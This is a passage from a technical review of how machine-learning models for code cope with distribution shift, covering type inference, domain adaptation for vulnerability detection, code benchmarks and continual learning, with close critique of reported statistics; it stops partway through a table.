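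Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *TypePro*, give the model more to work with. Their system collects the statements that affect a variable, including those in other functions that call the one in question. It then looks for classes whose fields and methods fit the way the code uses the variable, searching the project itself and 5,000 popular Python packages. GPT-4.1 receives both the statements and the candidate classes, and the most frequent of its 20 answers becomes the prediction. On a sample from ManyTypes4Py, this was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for Type4Py. The gap is widest where a fixed list of types hurts most:

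| System | Elementary types | Generic types | User-defined types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type4Py | 79.6% | 42.0% | 45.9% |
| Tiger | 88.9% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| TypePro | 93.2% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

TypePro takes about 2.5 seconds per prediction, while *Typify* takes about 5 milliseconds without a language model.

The samples and scoring rules differ between studies, so these numbers are comparable only within a study. For example, Mir and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.8% for Type4Py on ManyTypes4Py, Lin and colleagues report 61.9%, and *Typify* reports 51.2%. The 70.5% that Bharti and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1-mini therefore does not show that this model is worse than Type4Py. Language models may also have been trained on some of the answers, since the projects in ManyTypes4Py are public. On the other hand, the models in these studies are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may well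 do better.

### Whether the newer tools hold up across domains

No published test appears to compare any of these tools across application domains. Oh and Oh have a section on robustness, but it covers parameters, return values and categories of type. Lin and colleagues also use "robustness" to refer to categories of type. Better results on user-defined types suggest that the tools would lose less performance in a new domain, because unseen types seem to cause much of Type4Py's loss. Those results give little evidence about the rest of that loss, which occurs on types that are in the training data.

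*Typify* would be the easiest to test because it has a command that builds the search index from any annotated code and a setting that switches the search off. One could run it on the scientific test projects three times, with an index of web projects, an index of scientific projects and no index. The difference between the first two runs would be the loss from domain mismatch, and the third would show how well the usage analysis works alone.

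Language models are harder to test this way, because an outside researcher can't train GPT-4.1 on web code only. *TypyBench* (2025) scores models on whole repositories by how similar their predicted types are to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on AppWorld and 0.63 on OpenAI's Python library. The difference could be due to unfamiliar code, but it could also be that one repository has harder types than the other. A comparison between Flask and NumPy projects would have the same problem, since Type4Py scores lower on web code even after training on it.

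## Vulnerability detection, where alignment is reported to help

Feature alignment did not help Type4Py, but several studies of vulnerability detection report large gains from it. The detectors in these studies read one C function at a time and label it vulnerable or safe. This function has a flaw:

```c
void set_name(char *input, int length) {
    char name[32];
    memcpy(name, input, length);
}
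```

*Deep Domain Adaptation With Max-Margin Principle for Cross-Project Imbalanced Software Vulnerability Detection* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2024) shows two functions, one from the media player VLC and one from the image library LibPNG, that are written differently but misuse `memcpy` in the same way. Both use it to copy `length` bytes into a buffer that holds 32. If `length` is larger, the function overwrites whatever comes after the buffer in memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A detector that learned this pattern from VLC could in principle find it in LibPNG.

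Vulnerability detection suits alignment better than type inference does. It has only two classes, and both occur in every project, so no class is unseen. The detectors also have an ordinary label predictor, the kind DANN was designed for.

### From multimedia software to image libraries

Much of the evidence comes from one group and five open-source projects. The group trains on multimedia software and tests on image libraries:

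| Project | Role | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | Source | 187 | 5,427 | 3.3% |
| VLC | Source | 25 | 5,548 | 0.4% |
| Pidgin | Source | 42 | 8,268 | 0.5% |
| LibPNG | Target | 43 | 551 | 7.2% |
| LibTIFF | Target | 81 | 695 | 10.4% |

(Pidgin is a chat program, but the group counts it as multimedia software.)

In *Some software vulnerability real-world data sets*, Nguyen's group first replaces the names of a project's own variables and functions with generic ones such as `var1` and `func1`, and replaces numbers and strings with placeholders. In the example above, `name[32]` would become something like `var3[number]`, while `memcpy` would stay because it belongs to the standard library. This removes much of the vocabulary that differs between projects before any alignment, so even the detector without adaptation benefits somewhat.

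The group then splits the source project into 80% for training and 20% for validation. It uses 80% of the target project, without labels, for alignment and the other 20% for testing.

Its first method, SCDAN (2019), combines a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each function forwards and backwards, with DANN's domain classifier. It also penalises uncertain predictions on target functions and encourages similar predictions for similar functions. Both additions assume that vulnerable and safe functions form separate clusters, and they push the decision boundary into the gaps between those clusters.

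Dual-GD-DDAN followed in 2020. It aims to prevent the target functions from covering only part of the region that the source functions occupy, or the reverse. Each domain has its own feature extractor and domain classifier, and an extra loss keeps neighbouring functions together. A variant, Dual-GD-SDDAN, adds SCDAN's two penalties.

### DAM2P's max-margin classifier

DAM2P, which appeared in 2022 and in a journal version in 2024, keeps DANN's domain classifier but changes the label predictor. The new predictor borrows from the one-class support vector machine, which encloses the common class, here safe functions, and treats anything outside as an exception.

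A fixed random formula turns the features *h* into a longer vector φ(*h*) of 1,024 numbers. A flat boundary between these longer vectors corresponds to a curved one between the original features. Each function receives the score

*s* = *w* · φ(*h*) − ρ,

which should be positive for safe functions and negative for vulnerable ones. Training lowers

½‖*w*‖² + (1/N) [ Σ_safe max(0, −*s*) + Σ_vulnerable max(0, 1 + *s*) + *c* Σ_target max(0, −*s*) ] + λ L_align,

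where N is the number of functions in both domains and the first two sums run over the labelled source functions. A safe function costs nothing once *s* reaches 0, but a vulnerable one costs nothing only if *s* is −1 or lower. At *s* = −0.4, for example, it is already on the correct side of the boundary but still costs 0.6, so training moves it further away. The distance to the boundary is |*s*|/‖*w*‖, and the term ½‖*w*‖² therefore favours a wide margin. That margin matters most when there are few vulnerable examples to show where the boundary should be.

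The third sum treats every target function as safe, with a small weight *c* between 0.001 and 0.1. In effect, DAM2P assumes that most target functions are safe but lets a few stay on the vulnerable side at little cost. (The published formulas code vulnerable functions as +1, which would pull target functions towards the vulnerable side. The signs here follow the stated aim of enclosing the safe majority.)

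### The reported gains

These are the F1 scores that Nguyen and colleagues report, in percent. They call DANN "DDAN", and their detector without adaptation is VulDeePecker, a bidirectional LSTM:

| Source → target | No adaptation | DANN | DAM2P | Gain from DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin → LibPNG | 66.7 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 10.3 |
| FFmpeg → LibTIFF | 52.9 | 62.1 | 72.7 | 9.1 |
| FFmpeg → LibPNG | 75.0 | 84.2 | 93.3 | 9.2 |
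| VLC → LibPNG | 54.6 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 16.0 |
| Pidgin → LibTIFF | 56.4 | 59.3 | 72.7 | 2.9 |

DANN raised F1 on all five pairs, by an average of 9.5 points. DAM2P's average gain over no adaptation was 20.1 points. The average scores were 70.6% for DANN, 74.5% for SCDAN, 76.9% for Dual-GD-SDDAN and 81.3% for DAM2P.

Not all of DAM2P's gain comes from alignment. Nguyen and colleagues tested its parts separately on two pairs:

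| Version | FFmpeg → LibTIFF | FFmpeg → LibPNG |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.9 | 75.0 |
| DANN | 62.1 | 84.2 |
| Max-margin classifier, source functions only | 63.6 | 81.8 |
| Max-margin classifier, source and target functions | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| The same with alignment (DAM2P) | 72.7 | 93.3 |

With only source functions and no alignment, the max-margin classifier did about as well as DANN. When it also used target functions, adding alignment raised F1 by 3.5 points on LibTIFF and 9.1 on LibPNG.

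### Scores based on a few functions

LibPNG has only 43 vulnerable functions, so a 20% test set contains about nine. Finding one more raises recall by 11 points. The gains in the main table are therefore hard to interpret, and the methods don't seem to have been tested on the same functions.

Evidence for this comes from the percentages themselves. For VLC → LibPNG without adaptation, Nguyen and colleagues report a recall of 42.86%, a precision of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1.08%. In a test set this small, the only counts that fit are 3 of 7 vulnerable functions found and 1 false alarm among 93 safe functions. The same reasoning gives these counts for other methods on the same pair:

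| Method | Vulnerable functions found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3 of 7 | 1 of 93 | 54.6 |
| DANN | 6 of 9 | 2 of 91 | 70.6 |
| SCDAN | 4 of 6 | 1 of 94 | 72.7 |
| Dual-GD-DDAN | 5 of 7 | 2 of 93 | 71.4 |
| Dual-GD-SDDAN | 8 of 9 | 4 of 91 | 76.2 |

These counts are inferred, but they suggest that the methods were tested on different random samples, with six to nine vulnerable functions in each. Every row adds up to 100 functions, although a fifth of LibPNG would be 119. Nguyen and colleagues also describe their scores as averages over five runs, and averages would rarely match whole counts this closely. Some of the scores may be older, since the FFmpeg → LibPNG results for no adaptation, DANN and three other general methods are identical to two decimals to those published with Dual-GD-DDAN in 2020.

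If the detector without adaptation had found one more vulnerable function in VLC → LibPNG, its F1 would have risen from 54.6% to 66.7%. That 12-point increase is larger than DANN's average gain.

Pooling the inferred counts from all five pairs makes the comparison somewhat steadier. Without adaptation, the detector found 33 of 55 vulnerable functions (60%), and with DANN it found 36 of 50 (72%). Even if all these functions were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. DAM2P found about 87%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the same LibPNG functions can appear in three of the pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from this many separate functions.

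The validation sets are just as small. The group uses source validation data to choose which trained model to keep, and VLC's validation set contains only five vulnerable functions.

None of the methods trains on target labels, so all of them could be scored on the whole of LibPNG. This test would be easy to run, and it would be more reliable because one vulnerable function would change recall by only 2.3 points. It would also be closer to practice, because a user wants to scan the same project that supplied the unlabelled code.

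### Class imbalance and the limits of alignment

Vulnerable functions are rare in all five projects, but much rarer in the source projects than in the image libraries. Under perfect alignment, the lower bound on the combined error equals the difference between the source and target projects' shares of vulnerable functions. This bound is only 3.9 points for FFmpeg → LibPNG and 9.9 for Pidgin → LibTIFF, compared with at least 25.8 points in the type-inference experiment.

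This small limit on errors does not guarantee a high F1. A detector that labels every LibPNG function safe is wrong on only 7.2% of them, but its F1 is zero because it finds no vulnerabilities.

F1 has a stricter limit of its own. With perfect alignment, a detector that makes no mistakes on Pidgin flags 0.5% of Pidgin and therefore 0.5% of LibPNG, where 7.2% of functions are vulnerable. Even if every alarm is correct, F1 is at most

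2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 7.2) ≈ 13%.

The corresponding limits for all five pairs are well below what DANN achieved:

| Source → target | Difference in share vulnerable, in points | Highest possible F1 with perfect alignment and no source errors | Reported F1 with DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin → LibPNG | 6.7 | 13% | 76.9% |
| FFmpeg → LibTIFF | 7.1 | 48% | 62.1% |
| FFmpeg → LibPNG | 3.9 | 63% | 84.2% |
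| VLC → LibPNG | 6.8 | 12% | 70.6% |
| Pidgin → LibTIFF | 9.9 | 9% | 59.3% |

So either the alignment was imperfect or the detector raised many false alarms on the source projects. Imperfect alignment is more likely, and a difference of less than 10 points between the feature distributions would be enough to remove the limit on every pair. In a plot by Nguyen and colleagues, FFmpeg and LibPNG functions mix thoroughly after adaptation, but a difference of 4 points would be hard to see there.

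Two common remedies for class imbalance did little to improve the alignment methods. Nguyen and colleagues tried both on DANN, SCDAN and the two versions of Dual-GD-DDAN, with FFmpeg as the source. SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples of the rare class until the classes are balanced, lowered F1 in all eight tests, by between 0.9 and 8.1 points. Logit adjustment, which requires a larger margin for the rare class, raised F1 in three tests and lowered it in five.

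Nguyen and colleagues suspect that oversampling makes alignment more likely to mix vulnerable functions from one domain with safe ones from the other. The lower bound supports this explanation. If the domain classifier also receives the synthetic examples, the share of vulnerable functions in the source rises to half, and its difference from the share in LibPNG grows from 3.9 to 43 points. However, many of the observed changes are no larger than the effect of one or two functions.

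### The missing comparison with target labels

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compare DAM2P with ten other methods, none of which uses target labels. Without a detector trained on labelled image-library code, there is no way to tell how much of the loss from changing domains DAM2P recovers. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning would do better. The 80% of LibPNG that they use for alignment contains about 34 vulnerable functions, which is very few but still more than the 25 in all of VLC.

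The journal version doesn't fix this, because it has the same main results and the same kind of split as the earlier version. It also includes experiments with pretrained models, but these are hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on FFmpeg, CodeBERT, a language model for source code, reached an F1 of only 17.0% on LibTIFF and 2.6% on LibPNG, far below the much simpler LSTM. When Nguyen and colleagues used CodeBERT as the feature extractor in DAM2P, it labelled every function vulnerable. UniXcoder, another pretrained model, did slightly better in the same role, with 27.9% and 31.6%.

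Nguyen and colleagues conclude that detectors need methods designed for a change of domain, but DAM2P is such a method and it failed with both models. Problems with training seem at least as likely an explanation, especially since other researchers have successfully combined CodeBERT with alignment.

### MMD-based methods and negative transfer

Other groups have aligned features without a domain classifier. In CD-VulD (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a network first learns features from sequences of code tokens, a separate method then transforms them to reduce the difference between domains, and a classifier learns from the result. VulGDA (2023) represents each function as a graph and trains its feature extractor to lower the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

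Du, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Geometrical and Statistical Domain Adaptation for Cross-domain Code Vulnerability Detection*, argue that such methods risk negative transfer, where adaptation makes a model perform worse on the target domain than it would without adaptation. They attribute this risk to code in every project that has no counterpart elsewhere. For example, QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, may contain device code unlike anything in FFmpeg. A method that aligns all the code in both projects still has to place this device code among FFmpeg's functions, and if it ends up near the vulnerable ones, the detector raises false alarms.

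Their own method, MNCRI, tries to align only what the projects have in common. It looks for pairs of functions, one from each project, that are each among the other's 20 nearest neighbours. A contrastive loss then pulls the two functions in each pair together and pushes unrelated functions apart. MNCRI also lowers the MMD, but gives each target function the weight

2 × |*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the predicted probability that it is vulnerable. A function with *p* = 0.9 has a weight of 0.8, and one with *p* = 0.5 has no weight in the comparison between domains. This reduces the influence of functions that the detector is unsure about, but not of those it gets confidently wrong.

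Du and colleagues tested the methods on FFmpeg, QEMU and ReVeal, a separate collection of functions. These are the F1 scores they report, in percent, including those for the older methods. CodeT5 is a pretrained code model, used here without adaptation:

| Source → target | CodeT5 | SCDAN | CD-VulD | VulGDA | MNCRI with CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg → QEMU | 49.5 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 58.2 |
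| FFmpeg → ReVeal | 12.1 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 17.5 |
| QEMU → FFmpeg | 39.4 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| QEMU → ReVeal | 15.0 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| ReVeal → FFmpeg | 35.7 | 37.1 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 50.2 |
| ReVeal → QEMU | 20.4 | 22.2 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |

Only the first and last columns use the same feature extractor, so comparing them shows the effect of adaptation most clearly. The average gain is 11.1 points. It is about the same with CodeBERT, whose average F1 rises from 26.8% to 38.0%.

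However, the results don't demonstrate negative transfer. All three older methods, which align whole projects, score higher than unadapted CodeT5 on every pair. Removing parts of MNCRI also suggests that negative transfer is a small problem. Removing the weights on target functions lowers average F1 by only 0.9 points. Removing the contrastive loss lowers it by 4.0 points, but that loss also pulls together source functions with the same label, so some of its benefit may come from better use of the source labels. Weighted MMD alone still scores about 7 points higher than CodeT5.

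A detector can raise its F1 by flagging more functions, without getting better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. On FFmpeg → QEMU, precision calculated from the published recall and F1 is 42.9% for CodeT5 and 44.0% for MNCRI, while recall rises from 58.6% to 85.9%. Most of MNCRI's gain on this pair therefore comes from flagging more functions, which a lower decision threshold might also have achieved. On the other five pairs, both precision and recall improve, which a lower threshold alone would not normally achieve.

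Flagging every function as vulnerable would probably give an F1 about as good as MNCRI's on QEMU and FFmpeg, or better. Such a detector has 100% recall, and its precision is the share of functions that are vulnerable, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). It would match MNCRI's 58.2% on QEMU if 41% of the functions were vulnerable, and its 55.4% on FFmpeg if 38% were. Du and colleagues don't report these shares, but both projects come from the Devign dataset, which is close to balanced. On ReVeal, MNCRI's precision is only about 16.5%, so roughly five out of six alarms are false.

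Du and colleagues also tried adding labels for 20% of the target functions on FFmpeg → QEMU:

| Method | No target labels | 20% target labels |
|---|---|---|
| SCDAN | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| CD-VulD | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| VulGDA | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| MNCRI | 58.2 | 59.9 |

The labels raised F1 by only 0.4 to 2.2 points. Every method in the comparison still uses alignment, so this small gain is not good evidence against fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning CodeT5 on the same labels, without alignment, would show whether the labels contain little useful information or the alignment methods use them poorly.

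Du and colleagues also plot MNCRI's F1 on FFmpeg → QEMU, which requires target labels to compute, against the number of neighbours and the weights of the two alignment losses. F1 changes little over a wide range of values, so the choice of settings probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

### Newer tests on other datasets

Viet, Kim and Quang (2026), in *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection*, tested four detectors without adaptation on Devign, Juliet and two other datasets. Juliet consists of artificial programs written to contain known types of flaw, so this is a change in how researchers produced the data rather than in application domain. These F1 scores are on a scale from 0 to 1:

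| Detector | Trained and tested on Devign | Devign → Juliet | Juliet → Devign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| CodeBERT | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

On Devign, each detector scores 18 to 21 points lower when trained on artificial programs instead of real ones. GraphCodeBERT, which also uses the flow of data through a function, has the highest score in every column.

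Viet and colleagues find a much smaller loss between real projects than Du and colleagues do. They report an F1 of 0.78 for CodeBERT on different sub-projects of Devign, almost the same as its ordinary score. In Du and colleagues' experiments, CodeBERT reached only 46.7% from FFmpeg to QEMU and 38.2% in the opposite direction. Scoring may partly explain the difference. For CodeBERT on Devign, Viet and colleagues give a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.79, but the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.82. Their F1 could be an average over both classes, which would give credit for recognising safe functions.

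Viet and colleagues' figures suggest that models lose little performance when moved between real projects, in which case alignment could recover almost nothing. Szolnoki and Antal found much larger losses in their project-level test on Java, which suggests that alignment could recover more. Neither experiment includes alignment, so neither shows whether its reported gains would hold on these datasets.

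## Tests across many tasks and kinds of shift

The studies of type inference and vulnerability detection each tested one task under one kind of change. Type4Py's loss after training on web code, for example, could be due to type inference as a task, to Type4Py's design or to the difference between web and scientific code. A benchmark with several models, tasks and shifts can separate these causes. If all models lose about as much under the same change, the design of one model can't be the cause. If the change hurts one task and not another, the loss probably depends on which information each task uses.

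Such comparisons work best when only one thing changes at a time. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), for example, tests predictors of program correctness on the same programming problems in Python, C++ and Java, so a lower score in Java can't come from a different choice of problems.

### Early benchmarks

WILDS, released in 2021, is a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts. One of them, Py150, consists of 150,000 Python files from 8,421 GitHub repositories. The task is code completion, or predicting the next token (a name, operator or other basic unit of code). The WILDS researchers fine-tuned CodeGPT, a language model pretrained on code, on files from 5,477 repositories. They then tested it on other files from those repositories and on files from 2,471 new ones. They mainly measured accuracy on class and method names, which developers most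 often want completed.

With ordinary training, accuracy was 75.4% in familiar repositories and 67.9% in new ones. Because the researchers assigned repositories at random, the new ones should be no harder, so the 7.5-point loss comes from unfamiliarity. This is about the same as the 7 points of F1 that Type4Py gained from a file-level split. Over all tokens, including punctuation and keywords, the loss was 4.9 points.

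The researchers also tried three methods meant to make a model more robust, treating each training repository as a domain. CORAL here aligns the training repositories with each other. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features for which different repositories would need different final classifiers. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on the repositories where the loss is highest. None of them uses code from the test repositories. These are the accuracies in percent:

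| Method | Familiar repositories | New repositories | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 65.9 | 4.7 |
| IRM | 67.3 | 64.3 | 3.0 |
| Group DRO | 70.8 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

All three methods narrowed the gap between familiar and new repositories, but only because they did worse than ordinary training on both, and more so on familiar ones. Unlabelled data did not reliably help in WILDS either. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) tested several methods that use such data, including feature alignment, and found clear improvements on only two datasets, both of images.

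Py150 has one kind of shift. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, compared five. They used solutions to programming-contest problems, and the model had to recognise which problem a program solves. The test programs differed from the training programs in one of these ways:

- **Task:** they solve problems that are absent from the training data. These are unseen classes, so accuracy is zero by construction.
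- **Programmer:** other people wrote them.
- **Time:** they are the newest solutions.
- **Token:** they contain an unusual mix of tokens for their problem.
- **Syntax:** their concrete syntax trees, which record the full grammatical structure of a program, differ most from those of other solutions to the same problem.

The changes in accuracy on one dataset, Python75, show that both the model and the kind of shift matter. All figures are in percentage points:

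| Model | Programmer | Time | Token | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network that ignores token order | −1.1 | −4.2 | −48.9 | −30.1 |
| Convolutional network | −0.1 | −4.9 | −36.5 | −25.8 |
| CodeBERT | +0.2 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −12.5 |

Code from a new programmer made little difference to any of the three models. On code with unusual tokens, the simplest network lost half its accuracy, while CodeBERT lost hardly any. Hu and colleagues attribute this to CodeBERT's pretraining on several programming languages, although its architecture also differs from those of the other two.

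The token and syntax tests use programs chosen for being odd, which may be harder to classify whatever the training data. Checking this would require a model trained on similarly odd programs, which the study does not include.

### Held-out application domains

Neither benchmark changes the application domain, which Hu and colleagues listed as future work. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, do so for a different task, telling code written by a language model from code written by a person. Their dataset has over a million samples from three domains: general-purpose code, solutions to contest problems, and research and data-science code. They trained the same detector on each domain alone and on all three together. Its F1 scores in percent were:

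| Training data | General code | Contest code | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General code | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest code | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

The detector scores 44.5 points lower on contest code when it is trained on general code rather than on contest code. That loss is about seven times Type4Py's 6.2-point loss between web and scientific projects. Guessing would score about 50% on balanced classes, so very little of what the detector learned from general code carried over to contest code.

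Training on labelled examples from all three domains removed the problem. The combined detector matched the specialists on general and contest code, and on research code it beat the specialist by 15 points. The research-code specialist was weak, however, and even the detector trained on general code beat it on research code.

Orel and colleagues also trained detectors on one programming language and tested them on others. F1 averages 86.1% over the 30 pairs of different languages, compared with 55.9% over the six pairs of different domains, so for this task a new domain lowers F1 far more than a new language does.

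Some of that damage may come from how the researchers produced the AI-written samples. For contest problems, they gave language models the original problem statement. Much of the GitHub code came without instructions, so they had a model reconstruct instructions from the code. A detector could have learned the effects of these prompts as well as differences between the domains.

Newer detectors seem to handle shift better. The SemEval-2026 Task 13 competition provides contest solutions in three languages for training. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), the test data add five more languages as well as research and production code. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned a language model with a low learning rate and a single pass through the data. It reached an F1 of 0.789, compared with 0.305 for the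 competition's CodeBERT baseline. Neither score separates the effect of new domains from that of new languages.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports much smaller losses. Klassert trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a program the model has finished passes its tests. The model wrote the programs for tasks from BigCodeBench, which require Python libraries from seven domains, such as networking, visualisation and cryptography. For each domain, Klassert trained probes on the tasks that don't use that domain's libraries and tested them on the tasks that do.

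The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. The shortfall counts only losses, so a domain where the score rises contributes zero:

| Language model | AUROC with all domains in training, in percent | Mean shortfall on held-out domains, in points | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 68.4 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
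| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.7 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 64.1 | 0.1 | +2.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 73.1 | 1.8 | −1.4 |

Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. Probes trained on contest problems from LiveCodeBench scored 3.6 to 11.6 points lower on BigCodeBench than probes trained on BigCodeBench itself, and the loss in the opposite direction was 7.9 to 12.7 points.

There are three reasons to interpret the small domain losses cautiously. The probes were only moderately accurate to begin with. The language models had probably trained on code from every domain, so the held-out domain was new only to the probes. Klassert also compares scores on different sets of tasks. For Nemotron, AUROC was 8.5 points higher on networking tasks when the probe had not trained on any, presumably because those tasks are easier to judge. A probe trained on networking tasks might have scored higher still.

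### Five models, seven tasks and five shifts

Shi and colleagues compared many more combinations by fine-tuning five models on ordinary training data and testing each on ordinary and shifted data. One model, RoBERTa, had been trained on English text, and the other four, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART, had been trained on code. All five date from 2019 to 2021. They did not test large decoder-only models, the kind used in current coding assistants.

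The five shifts are in syntax, tokens, programmer, time and programming language; none is a change of application domain. Shi and colleagues took the shifts for classifying contest solutions from CodeS. For most other tasks, they created syntax and token shifts by automatically rewriting each test example in a way meant to preserve its behaviour. "Syntax shift" therefore means unusual programs in some rows of the table below and rewritten programs in others.

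One of the tasks is retrieval, where a model ranks functions by how well they match an English description. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over all queries of 1 divided by the correct function's rank. If the correct function comes first for one query, second for another and tenth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 53%.

The table gives the range of changes across models, in percentage points:

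| Task | Score | Syntax shift | Token shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, Java250 | Accuracy | −12.3 to −6.4 | −11.0 to −6.3 |
| Classification, Python75 | Accuracy | −15.7 to −12.6 | −4.6 to −1.7 |
| Classification, Python800 | Accuracy | +1.2 to +2.1 | −9.9 to −8.2 |
| Defect detection | F1 | −0.6 to +3.3 | −8.6 to −0.8 |
| Detection of duplicated code | F1 | −0.4 to +0.1 | −4.9 to −1.5 |
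| Retrieval, Java | MRR | −0.2 to +0.2 | −19.6 to −11.9 |
| Retrieval, Python | MRR | −1.2 to −0.6 | −41.4 to −30.4 |
| Program repair, short functions | Exact match | −10.9 to −10.6 | −5.8 to −2.8 |
| Program repair, longer functions | Exact match | −7.9 to −6.9 | −5.5 to −2.1 |

The choice of model matters least here. Within a row, the models never differ by more than 11 points, whereas the token shift lowers performance by less than 1 point in some settings and by 41 points in another. This is consistent with the large differences between models in CodeS, where the worst results came from small networks without pretraining.

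Which shift does more harm depends partly on the task. Retrieval matches a description to the words in a function, so changing names can remove the main clue, while rewriting a loop leaves those words in place. In program repair, the syntax shift does more harm, cutting CodeT5's rate of exactly correct repairs on short functions from 21.9% to 11.0%.

But even within one task, the same shift can have opposite effects on different datasets. Python75 and Python800 both contain contest solutions in Python, yet unusual syntax lowers accuracy on one and raises it on the other. This is probably not due to chance, because Hu and colleagues found it in all three of their pretrained models. Shi and colleagues suggest that structural changes interact with patterns specific to each dataset, but this explains little about why the effects differ.

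Hu and colleagues report that GraphCodeBERT gains 1.6 points under the token shift on Python800, whereas Shi and colleagues report a loss of 8.2. Hu and colleagues' figures are identical to those for CodeBERT under the syntax shift, so they are probably a copying error.

F1 can stay stable while a model's behaviour changes a lot. In defect detection, CodeBERT's F1 fell by only 0.2 points under the syntax shift, but its precision dropped by 18 points and its recall rose by 37. It flagged far more functions as defective after the rewriting, so a developer would notice more false alarms.

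A change of programmer never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points, and on Python75 the models did slightly better on newer solutions. Shi and colleagues also tested code generation after library interfaces changed. CodeT5's solve rate fell by 5.9 percentage points and PLBART's rose by 2.4, but the test has only 134 problems.

The largest loss, up to 67.7 points, was in translation between Java and C#. The dataset contains only these two languages, so models trained to translate in one direction were apparently tested in the other, which is closer to a new task than to a change in the kind of code. Exact match fell to zero for both models in both directions.

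### Detecting shifted inputs

A tool that recognised unfamiliar code could warn its user or ask for labels. Shi and colleagues tested nine detectors of such code on the classification tasks. They again used AUROC, which here is the probability that a shifted input gets a higher score than an ordinary one. No detector exceeded 58.5% under the syntax shift, and the best result under the token shift was 66.3%.

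In practice, a detector must accept most ordinary inputs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of them, the best detector caught only 10.6% of inputs with shifted syntax, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a large loss doesn't make a shift easy to detect. However, the loss of 12.6 to 15.7 points that they cite comes from Python75 alone, while the AUROC is an average over five datasets. On three of those, the syntax shift barely reduced performance or improved it. The detectors may have done better on Python75 than they did on average.

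Hu and colleagues' results point that way. Their simplest detector flags an input when the model gives its top answer a low probability. For the convolutional network, these are the accuracy losses in points, followed by the detector's AUROC in percent:

| Dataset | Programmer | Token | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python75 | 0.1 / 48.2 | 36.5 / 82.8 | 25.8 / 77.9 |
| Java250 | 3.0 / 53.7 | 23.2 / 68.7 | 10.8 / 60.3 |
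| Python800 | 10.3 / 58.1 | 25.4 / 64.5 | 0.1 / 49.7 |

With the time shift on Python75 included, the correlation between loss and AUROC is 0.95. This makes sense if the network is less confident where it makes mistakes. The correlation may not hold for pretrained models. A fair test would compare loss and detectability on each dataset.

The best signal also depends on the task. In retrieval, the score of the best-matching function detected the token shift with an AUROC of 87.3% but was no better than guessing at detecting the syntax shift, which hardly affected retrieval. In translation, one signal reached 99.3%, but it requires the correct translation, which a user wouldn't have.

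*Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used the match between comments and code in a similar way. Its detector recognised pairs from another dataset and comments attached to the wrong function. But neither it nor the other methods could detect smaller changes, such as shuffled comments or bugs, when trained without shifted examples.

### Adaptation with labels and the problem of forgetting

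Shi and colleagues then adapted the models, always with labelled examples of the shifted code. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods meant to prevent forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) had already studied forgetting in code models.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to change parameters that were important for the original data. It minimises

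L = L_new + (β/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i\*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the new examples, θ_i\* is the value of parameter *i* before adaptation, F_i estimates how important that parameter was, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Replay instead mixes old examples into the training and minimises L_new + L_old.

In each cell below, the score on shifted data comes first and the score on the original test data second, both in percent:

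| Setting | Before | Fine-tuning | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, syntax (CodeBERT, Java250) | 81.5 / 93.6 | 82.0 / 93.5 | 82.1 / 93.6 | 82.4 / 93.7 |
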